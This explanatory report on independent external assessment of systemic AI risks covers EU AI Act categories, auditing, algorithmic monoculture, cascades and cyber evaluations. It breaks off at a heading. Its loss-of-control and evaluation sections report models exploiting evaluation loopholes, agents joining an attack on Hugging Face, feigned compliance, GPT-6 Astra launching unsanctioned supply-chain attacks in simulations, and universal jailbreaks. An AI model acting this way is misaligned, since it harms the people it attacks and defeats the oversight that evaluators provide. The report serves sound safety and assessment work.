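# Independent external assessment of systemic risks from high-risk AI systems

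## What is assessed, by whom, and why from outside

External assessment of AI is the examination of an AI model, a product built on it, or the company that makes it, by people outside that company. They may test the model, compare the company's safety claims with its records, or investigate failures. Government institutes, universities, non-profit laboratories and commercial auditors all do some of this work. The hardest thing they look for is *systemic risk*, a risk of harm that spreads beyond the users of one product to a whole market, infrastructure or society. Examples include a model that lets amateurs attack a power grid, and a hiring program that thousands of employers use and that rejects the same people at every one of them.

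A *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A *system* is the product built around one or more models, including its interface, filters and connections to other software. The company that builds either is the *developer*, called the "provider" in EU law.

### What "systemic" means

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that one failure brings down others. A bank fails and cannot repay what it owes a second bank. The second bank sells assets quickly to raise cash, and their price falls. A third bank that holds the same assets now looks insolvent, so its depositors withdraw their money. The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 is the usual example. Each bank may have looked sound to a supervisor who examined it alone, because the danger lay in the connections between banks.

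The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union, defines systemic risk differently. Under point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products and businesses that depend on it. "High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes any harm that a middling model could equally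 cause, however far it spreads.

Chain reactions are central to the financial idea of systemic risk but have only a small place in the European one. They come last in the long list of dangers in *Recital 110*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the Act's preamble. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document, drafted by independent experts, that shows developers of general-purpose models one way to comply with the Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, available from the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats "compounding or cascading" as a contributing feature of systemic risk, not an essential one.

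The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" in a third sense, only for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It classes cyberattacks, manipulation and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Those are the dangers that the Code specifies as systemic, so the two lists of systemic risks do not overlap.

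### High-risk systems and models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to AI systems and "systemic risk" to general-purpose models, so the two terms are not grades on one scale. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is high-risk because of the use its developer intends, while a model carries systemic risk because of what it can do, regardless of intended use. The phrase "systemic risks from high-risk AI systems" therefore joins two categories that the Act keeps apart.

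*High-risk AI systems*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that EU law already requires a third party to check, such as certain medical devices. The second covers listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the example of a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a "top 5". The Commission would class this tool as high-risk even though recruiters may overrule the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision and a developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by putting a human in the loop.

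According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, developers of high-risk AI systems in seven of the eight areas check their own systems before sale, under a procedure called internal control. They don't need a *notified body*, a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such checks. In the eighth area, biometrics, some developers do need one. Under internal control, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* page, the developer verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies its own design and development process. National authorities supervise all this, and the Commission has the power to bring in notified bodies later.

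The Act presumes systemic risk in any general model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, the Code's lead drafters wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. A developer that has signed the Code must assess the model's systemic risks before release, decide whether they are acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office and keep monitoring the model afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer must also bring in independent assessors under specified conditions. So a product classed as high-risk may reach the market after assessment by its maker alone, while a general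 model with no particular use may need independent assessment.

The two regimes meet when a software firm builds its tool for ranking job applicants on a general model rented from a frontier developer. The firm is responsible for the hiring tool and the developer for the model, but the firm needs information about the model to do its own checks and cannot inspect it directly. Article 25(4) of the Act, as amended this year (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), therefore requires the two to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the firm will get. Even when no second firm is involved, the European Commission would treat a general assistant as high-risk if its developer markets it as good for everything and does not consistently exclude uses such as hiring. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising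 shows recruiters using the assistant.

Suppose the rented model slightly marks down people with a gap in their employment. A careful firm may catch this in its own tool. But if forty firms rent the same model, the same applicants are penalized at all of them, and no single firm's check covers that combined effect. The model's developer is better placed to see it. The Code includes discriminatory bias among the tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, but not among the four risks it specifies in advance. The shared penalty is a systemic risk from a high-risk system in the ordinary sense of those words, yet both sets of legal checks can miss it.

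### Kinds of assessment, kinds of assessor

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" to mean the same thing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) usefully distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audits and conformity assessments, which check a claim or the person or body behind it.

A model evaluator examines what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what someone could make it do. The evaluator might have the model attack a practice network and count how many machines it breaks into. Ziosi and colleagues caution that measuring a capability is not enough to measure risk. Risk also depends on who would use the capability and against what defences.

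An auditor starts with a claim the company has made. If the company says it monitors for misuse around the clock, the auditor asks for the logs and the staff rota and judges them against a stated standard. An auditor needs non-public information to do this, while an evaluator can sometimes work without it.

A *conformity assessment* is a procedure for determining whether a product meets the legal requirements for sale. EU law uses the term regardless of who carries out the procedure, so the assessor need not be external, as with the hiring tool.

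An incident investigator determines what happened, why, and whether it could happen again. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Investigators can learn as much from a near miss, where such an incident could have occurred but did not.

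Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a ranking tool can pass its conformity assessment even if nobody has tested whether the model inside it can write malware.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, describes a spectrum from first-party to third-party assessment. The developer carries out first-party assessment itself, a contractor it hires carries out second-party assessment, and a body independent of the developer carries out third-party assessment. The contractor is external but not clearly independent. The Code's definition of "independent external", in the Future of Life Institute copy, rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and any control by the developer over the conclusions. Whether a single fee amounts to financial dependence is a matter of judgement, but a firm that depends on one client's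 fees would surely not qualify. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early, supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of a bad result.

Some assessors don't fit neatly on the spectrum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models. A competitor is not under the developer's control, but it has its own interests and may hope for leniency when its own models are assessed. A government institute has no sales to protect, but it may answer to a minister who wants the industry to grow.

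### Why from outside, and why not

The most obvious reason for outside assessment is that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer that finds a serious hazard in its own model may have to delay a release, spend money on safeguards or give up a market, and the people who decide how thoroughly to test work for the company that would lose out. They can understate a hazard without lying, by stopping tests once the results look good or by choosing the milder of two reasonable interpretations. Developers also have reasons to be careful, including reputation and liability, and their safety staff are often sincere. But a customer, a regulator or a rival government cannot tell just from reading a developer's report whether it assessed the risks honestly. An independent check is therefore useful even when it only confirms what the developer found, because it gives people who do not trust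 the developer a reason to believe the result.

The other main reason is that the people harmed can be people who never chose the product. Buyers can put pressure on the maker of a bad product if they notice that it is bad and can buy elsewhere. A job applicant did not buy the tool that ranks them and may not know that it exists. The European Commission justifies its treatment of recruitment partly by the imbalance between applicants and employers or recruiters, who hold a great deal of information about candidates, the job and the labour market. It also says on its general *AI Act* page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to establish. Rejected applicants see only their own rejection, so discrimination that shows up in the pattern across thousands of rejections can be found only by someone with access to them all.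 Systemic risks from frontier models can affect people even further removed from the developer, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers go down in an AI-assisted attack, who have no dealings with the developer at all.

*FLARE-AI* argues that potential evaluators outside the companies far outnumber those inside, have expertise the companies lack, and can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

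Outside assessors, however, know less than the developer. The developer's staff have watched the model through training, can inspect its internal workings and can ask the colleagues who built it. An assessor who can only send questions and read answers has much weaker tools, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which such testing missed risks. Assessment also takes time and money, especially when a realistic test needs many qualified people or a lot of computing power. Companies often update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, so a finding may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

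Each additional person with deep access to a model could leak a trade secret or the model itself, and a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons is itself dangerous. Assessors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to pass.

Giving assessors more access would address the first of these doubts, their ignorance, but worsen the last, because more access means more chances of a leak. That risk is a reason to take care over how assessors are given access, more so for some kinds of access than for others. It is a poor reason to keep them out altogether, because the developer's own team has a conflict of interest however good it is. But a weak assessment can do harm, which advocates of external assessment tend to overlook. If people relax because an outsider has approved a model after seeing very little of it,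 they may be worse off than with no approval at all.

### From promises to duties

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that both insiders and outsiders would test their models before release, but the promise was not legally binding. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI safety summit and asked for the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are documents on how they plan to manage severe risks. Most such efforts remained voluntary. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for hiring tools were due to begin on the same day, but delays in technical standards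 have pushed them back to December 2027. Even where laws exist, they seldom provide for outside assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions fall into both groups because they let the developer choose. Where independent assessment is included, it mostly takes place at certification, after the developer has built the model.

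## How harm from AI becomes systemic

Most harm from AI stays small, as when a chatbot gives one person bad advice or a bank's fraud filter blocks a legitimate payment. Harm becomes systemic only if it multiplies enough to affect a whole market or society. A capable model can give a handful of attackers the power of a large organisation. When many organisations depend on the same model, its failure can affect all of them at once. A failure in one system can set off failures in others, and people can lose control of a model that is running in thousands of copies. An effect too small to notice in one conversation can add up over millions of conversations.

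### A few people who can harm many

Some kinds of attack are rare mainly because few people know how to carry them out. Suppose that a thousand people in a country want to cripple its hospitals' computers, but only two have the skill. If a new model can coach a tenth of them through the work, the country will have about a hundred capable attackers, although nobody's intentions have changed. Each attacker can injure thousands of people who have never used the model. This danger does not depend on wide use, because one user in ten million may be enough to cause such harm.

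The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about risks that developers could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that a novice would succeed. Testing that directly would be unethical, so assessors have to infer the danger from tests of parts of the task.

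Bengio and colleagues describe growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which can cover only the attacks the companies noticed.

Financial authorities fear that such attacks could spread through shared suppliers. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers, summarised by the FSB (2026), he warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence across markets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he was especially worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers". A bank with excellent defences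 may use the same cloud or payments supplier as its rivals, so one break-in at that supplier can stop them all. Customers who cannot tell which banks are in trouble may then withdraw their money from sound ones.

AI also helps defenders find and repair the same flaws, so a stronger model does not necessarily lead to more successful attacks. But defenders have to install the repair at every bank and hospital, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed it yet.

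### One model behind many organisations

If a hundred hospitals each have a 2% chance in any year that their AI system fails seriously, an average of two systems fail each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail in the same year is about 1 in 29,000. If all the hospitals share one model that fails everywhere at once, most years pass without any failure, but there is a 2% chance each year that all hundred systems fail.

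| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Chance of ten or more | Chance of all hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred independent systems | 2 | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| Four independent models, 25 hospitals each | 2 | 7.8% | 0.00002% |
| One shared model | 2 | 2% | 2% |

The average number of hospital failures is the same in every row, but the harm differs because neighbouring hospitals can take the patients when two fail, while there may be no neighbours left to do so when a hundred fail. Using four suppliers instead of one makes a failure of ten or more hospitals more likely, but usually limits it to 25 hospitals. The better choice therefore depends on how many closures the other hospitals can cover.

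An assessor who examines a single hospital will find a 2% risk in all three arrangements. A good safety record is also weak evidence, because with one shared model there is an 82% chance of ten years without a failure.

Shared models seldom fail so completely. Suppose instead that each hospital has a 1% chance of failure from its own causes and a 1% chance from a fault in the common model. Each hospital's total risk is still just under 2%, but there is now a 1% chance that all hundred fail together. That is about 300 times the chance of ten or more failures if every system were independent.

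The table is based on the assumption that different models fail independently, but there is good evidence that they do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

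A hospital that picks a different supplier to spread its risk may therefore gain less protection than it expects. The study predates the current generation of models, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the 60% figure may not apply to hospital software. The link between accuracy and agreement is more worrying because it suggests the problem could grow as models improve.

Harm from AI may become systemic through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects in the larger model can pass to every model distilled from it. Models from many different brands could then share a weakness that an attacker would need to discover only once.

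### What shared algorithms do to hiring

Researchers call reliance on the same algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do damage even in normal times, without an unusual event like a crop disease.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

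Consider the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, it always gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking of equal accuracy, it would get its own first choice whenever the two firms' first choices differed. Write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the first and second candidates in its own ranking, and σ₁ for the value of its rival's first choice. The average gain from independence is then

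E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

which is the gap between the firm's first and second choices, counted only when the firms disagree about who is best. Under natural assumptions about ranking errors this gain is positive, so at equal accuracy a firm does better to differ from its rival.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where its extra accuracy exactly offsets the loss of independence. At that point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well, on average, with the algorithm or a human evaluator. But a firm with a human evaluator does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Two firms that both use the algorithm would therefore both gain if they both went back to human evaluators. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm does best to adopt it whatever the other does, and both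 end up with worse hires than if both had used human evaluators.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the two firms would hire the two best candidates and the problem would disappear. Unlike in the theorem, real firms also hire more than one person, and candidates can turn down offers. Still, the result undermines a common defence of shared tools, that a tool that is more accurate for each employer must be better for all of them.

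Kleinberg and Raghavan measured harm to employers, while Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people who receive the decisions. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, and their decisions are independent, 12.5% of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the true figure is 25%, the ratio is 2.

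In experiments on credit and census data, systems trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than systems trained on different samples from the same source. The two sets of systems had nearly identical error rates, so an accuracy check would have missed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an ordinary fairness audit comparing groups could miss it too.

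In the image experiments, contrary to expectation, systems built on a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the shared model's broader training data may have kept the systems from learning quirks of the small dataset. The results also depended considerably on how developers adapted the shared model. Counting the firms that use a model is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their decisions.

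More recently, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had chosen by coin toss, this would have happened about 1% of the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before *post-training*, the stage that makes a model follow instructions and give useful answers, and 17.3% after it.

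Most of the increase came from better judgement, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more often about who was the weaker candidate. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, and the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40, against 14.5% for younger ones. This age gap matters more than the overall rate, since some applicants are poor candidates for a job. Real recruiters use fuller CVs and often larger models, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

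Hiring with language models can shut many applicants out of interviews, but monoculture can also help those who find work. When Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview even though the employers chose their models at random. Independent choices would have left out about 0.3%. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. The applicants who found work got better matches, by their own preferences, when all employers used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also became less of an advantage. With a single model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose their models at random.

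A high exclusion rate shows who is harmed if a shared tool is wrong, but it does not by itself prove that the tool has made the labour market worse.

### Failures that spread from system to system

Correlated failures have a common cause. In a cascade, each failure causes the next, so the systems need nothing in common except a connection. If each failure triggers *r* others on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) failures in total. That is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until no connected systems are left to fail. Slightly tighter connections can therefore lead to many more failures, and testing one system on its own cannot measure *r*.

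The best-known cases come from trading. In a flash crash, automated traders respond to falling prices by selling, which pushes prices down further. One of the first major examples hit the American market in stock-index futures on 6 May 2010. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) discuss flash crashes in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system. They note that these crashes have so far done limited damage, with prices recovering quickly and few institutions suffering, but warn that AI could speed up reactions elsewhere in finance and spread a crash beyond high-speed traders.

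The same report examines how eleven features of current AI affect five sources of financial instability: mismatched liquidity, common exposures, interconnection, a lack of substitutes, and borrowing. The difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five. Concentration among suppliers and the similarity of their models each worsen four. These are expert judgements about which mechanisms exist, and the report does not estimate how strong they are.

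In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps rapidly (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). By November the committee was examining what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports its warning that such agents could amplify volatility and shortages of ready cash.

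The reliability of the reassuring part of that judgement depends on what regulators can see. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) noted that financial firms rely on a few AI suppliers that may be hard to replace. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the board's view that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks and lacked data on supplier dependence and market correlations. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) reports that the board has since proposed twelve sound practices for financial institutions. A bank could follow all twelve and still not know whether its rivals' AI agents will sell when its own do.

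Evidence on AI agents is more limited outside finance. An *agent* is a system that can take actions towards a goal with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. Claude lost money in Anthropic's office, partly because staff talked it into discounts. A later version, with better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But the improved system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*.

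The experiment shows that an agent can work well in one setting and fail in another where people treat it differently, though it involved one shop and trivial sums of money and proves nothing about whole economies. In a market of agents, many of the customers would also be agents, and they could exploit a weakness much faster than office workers can. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in the real world.

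### Losing control of a model

The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control can begin when training gives a model a tendency that its developer did not intend and tests fail to reveal. The developer then gives the model access to computers and other tools, and the model acts on the tendency. If the model can hide what it is doing or resist correction, the people in charge may find out too late. The harm becomes systemic because every copy of the model has the same tendency.

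There is evidence for the early steps. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can escape notice before release. Agents have also acted together outside their limits. According to the independent evaluator METR, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The last step, in which people can no longer stop or correct a model, is much more speculative. Cecchetti and colleagues list it as a potential feature of AI rather than an existing one. They add that people might believe they were in control when a model was only pretending to comply.

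People can also lose control of an AI system even if it never resists them. If a hospital can no longer schedule operations without its AI system, its managers may be unable in practice to switch it off, even though the switch works.

### Effects that build up slowly

Such dependence can grow through many reasonable decisions, none of which would count as an incident on its own. For example, a doctor who gets good advice from an AI system may check it less often and eventually lose some of the skill needed to check it. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that advice came from an AI followed it even when it conflicted with other information and their own interests.

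According to research that Cecchetti and colleagues review, people take longer to trust algorithms than to trust other people, but lose that trust faster after a mistake. If millions of savers had gradually come to rely on similar financial advice from algorithms, the discovery of a serious flaw could lead them all to withdraw their money at once.

Mass persuasion works in a similar way. Suppose 30 million voters regularly consult assistants with the same political slant, and the slant changes one in 200 of their votes. That changes 150,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, though hardly any of those voters would notice. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare large groups with different exposure to the assistants.

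Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments, and hundreds of millions of people use the leading systems every week. Neither fact establishes a large effect on society. People in an experiment read what the researchers give them, whereas voters ignore many messages and hear opposing ones. Assistants that differ can offset one another's influence, but a slant shared by all the popular models would not be offset in this way.

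### What the EU's Code requires developers to look for

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines them as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by making them easier for newcomers.
- **Loss of control:** as described above, for example through deception or self-replication by the model.
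- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

For all other risks, the Code gives six contributing characteristics to help the developer judge whether a risk is systemic. The risk may increase with a model's capabilities or with its reach. It may develop faster than people can respond, set off other risks or chain reactions, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. Its impact may also be asymmetric, meaning that a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

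| Pathway | Most relevant characteristics | Must every signatory assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| A few people harm many | Asymmetric impact | Yes, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Many organisations share a failure | Reach | No |
| Failures cascade between systems | Chain reactions, speed | No |
| People lose control of a model | Capability, difficulty of reversal | Yes |
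| Effects build up slowly | Reach, difficulty of reversal | Manipulation only |

The Code can still cover a risk marked "no" in the table. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, taking into account examples such as harm to critical infrastructure, economic security, mental health and non-discrimination. They must consider how many businesses use the model and how it interacts with other AI systems. They could therefore consider the failure of a hundred hospitals. But the developer decides whether that qualifies as a systemic risk, and could reject it by arguing that a less advanced model might cause the same failure.

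The developer also has more freedom in how it judges these other risks. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. For the others, it may use other criteria where such levels do not fit. That flexibility makes sense for correlated failure, which depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do. But a developer knows little about its customers' backup systems and even less about its competitors' customers, so it may be unable to estimate the risk.

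Slow effects also fall partly outside the Code's list of risks. The Code's definition of manipulation plainly covers a campaign that uses a model to deceive voters, but it probably doesn't cover an unintended slant in a popular assistant, since nobody is using the slant strategically. The list does not include growing dependence on AI.

### The dispute over the word "systemic"

These gaps are partly deliberate. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. They have a practical case, because catastrophic misuse could kill many people before anyone learned from experience, and few people have the expertise to assess it. The same experts recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and warned that it lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. Without that capacity,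 the office could easily spend its time on lesser problems.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its focus for a similar reason. It concentrates on risks at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, and do not suggest that those harms are unimportant.

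Those who stress social and structural harm reply that the most capable model is not always the most dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues call a harm systemic when it can be seen only by looking across the many decision-makers who treat the same person. On that view, a mediocre hiring tool can cause systemic harm if enough employers use it. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely different firms' biases match. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the AI Act, with its emphasis on protecting individuals and limiting firms' legal liability, may not do enough about systemic risk. The Act's preamble supports a broad reading of the term, since Recital 110, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists bias that endangers whole communities and disinformation that threatens democratic values as systemic risks.

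The two sides are partly answering different questions. The structural view better explains how harm spreads, because the hospital calculation gives the same result however capable the model is. The narrow view is easier to defend as a rule about what one developer must do, since a company can test its own model for dangerous abilities but cannot inspect the whole market. It is less convincing if it leaves nobody responsible for market-wide risks. It also assumes that those risks have little to do with the frontier, which the findings of Kim and colleagues call into question. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, the risk of correlated failure grows with capability.

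## Testing a model from outside

An external evaluation turns a feared harm into tasks that a model can attempt under controlled conditions. The evaluator chooses a risk scenario, builds tasks to represent it, draws out the model's best performance and runs the tasks repeatedly. The evaluator then compares the scores with human performance and with a level of ability defined as dangerous, and writes a report. A poor choice at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

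### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an evaluation of this kind on 1 December 2026. Its scenario was a model breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Such a model would let a criminal with money but no expertise attack targets that used to require a skilled team.

To make the scenario measurable, AISI built a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find. This guarantees that the task has a solution but makes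 it easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had no planted path. Its aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to find out whether a model could discover and use a way in by itself.

The next step is *elicitation*, which means drawing out the most a model can do. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. AISI tested a pre-release version of the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November.

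| Model | Finished runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish. This is harmless if they stopped because a computer crashed, but it would make the model look better than it is if they stopped because the model got stuck.

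A human baseline helps readers judge how alarming a score is. AISI's earlier range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a small network. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives AISI's estimate that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* puts the human time for what appears to be the same range at about 14 hours, so the baseline is rough.

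A better way to test whether AI will help unskilled attackers is to compare people who have AI with people who don't. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this kind that AISI commissioned, in which 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Such trials take months, so evaluators seldom run one for each new model.

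OpenAI itself set the threshold for Zero Energy. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public report appeared about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test does not show that the model could break into a real company whose staff were watching. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the range was not easy, and 12 successes in 12 attempts are unlikely to be luck. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Now that models solve it every time, evaluators can use the range to compare strong models only by speed and cost.

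### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Zero Energy tested capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. A success shows that the model can do that task, but a failure shows only that this evaluator did not get it to succeed with the time and computing power available.

A test of tendency measures what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one run before the model's release. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Another language model simulated the environment, so no action could reach the real world. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. It took such actions in 29.2% of the simulations, according to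 *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Two earlier OpenAI models did so less often.

The comparison between models is more informative than the 29.2% itself, which depends on the scenarios AISI chose. AISI had also turned off the filters meant to block such activity. The figure therefore does not predict how often the public version would attack anyone, especially during ordinary tasks such as writing a letter.

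Safeguard tests check whether someone can get past a model's protections. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces *universal jailbreaks* against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's protections across many requests. A single working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but if a team searches for a month and finds none, that shows only that the safeguard withstood that team's attempts during that time.

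These tests are most useful together. A model that can break into networks may pose little danger to the public while its safeguards hold, but if someone steals the model and removes the safeguards, the capability result becomes the relevant one. A strong tendency to attack matters much less in a model that is too weak to succeed.

### What a clean result proves

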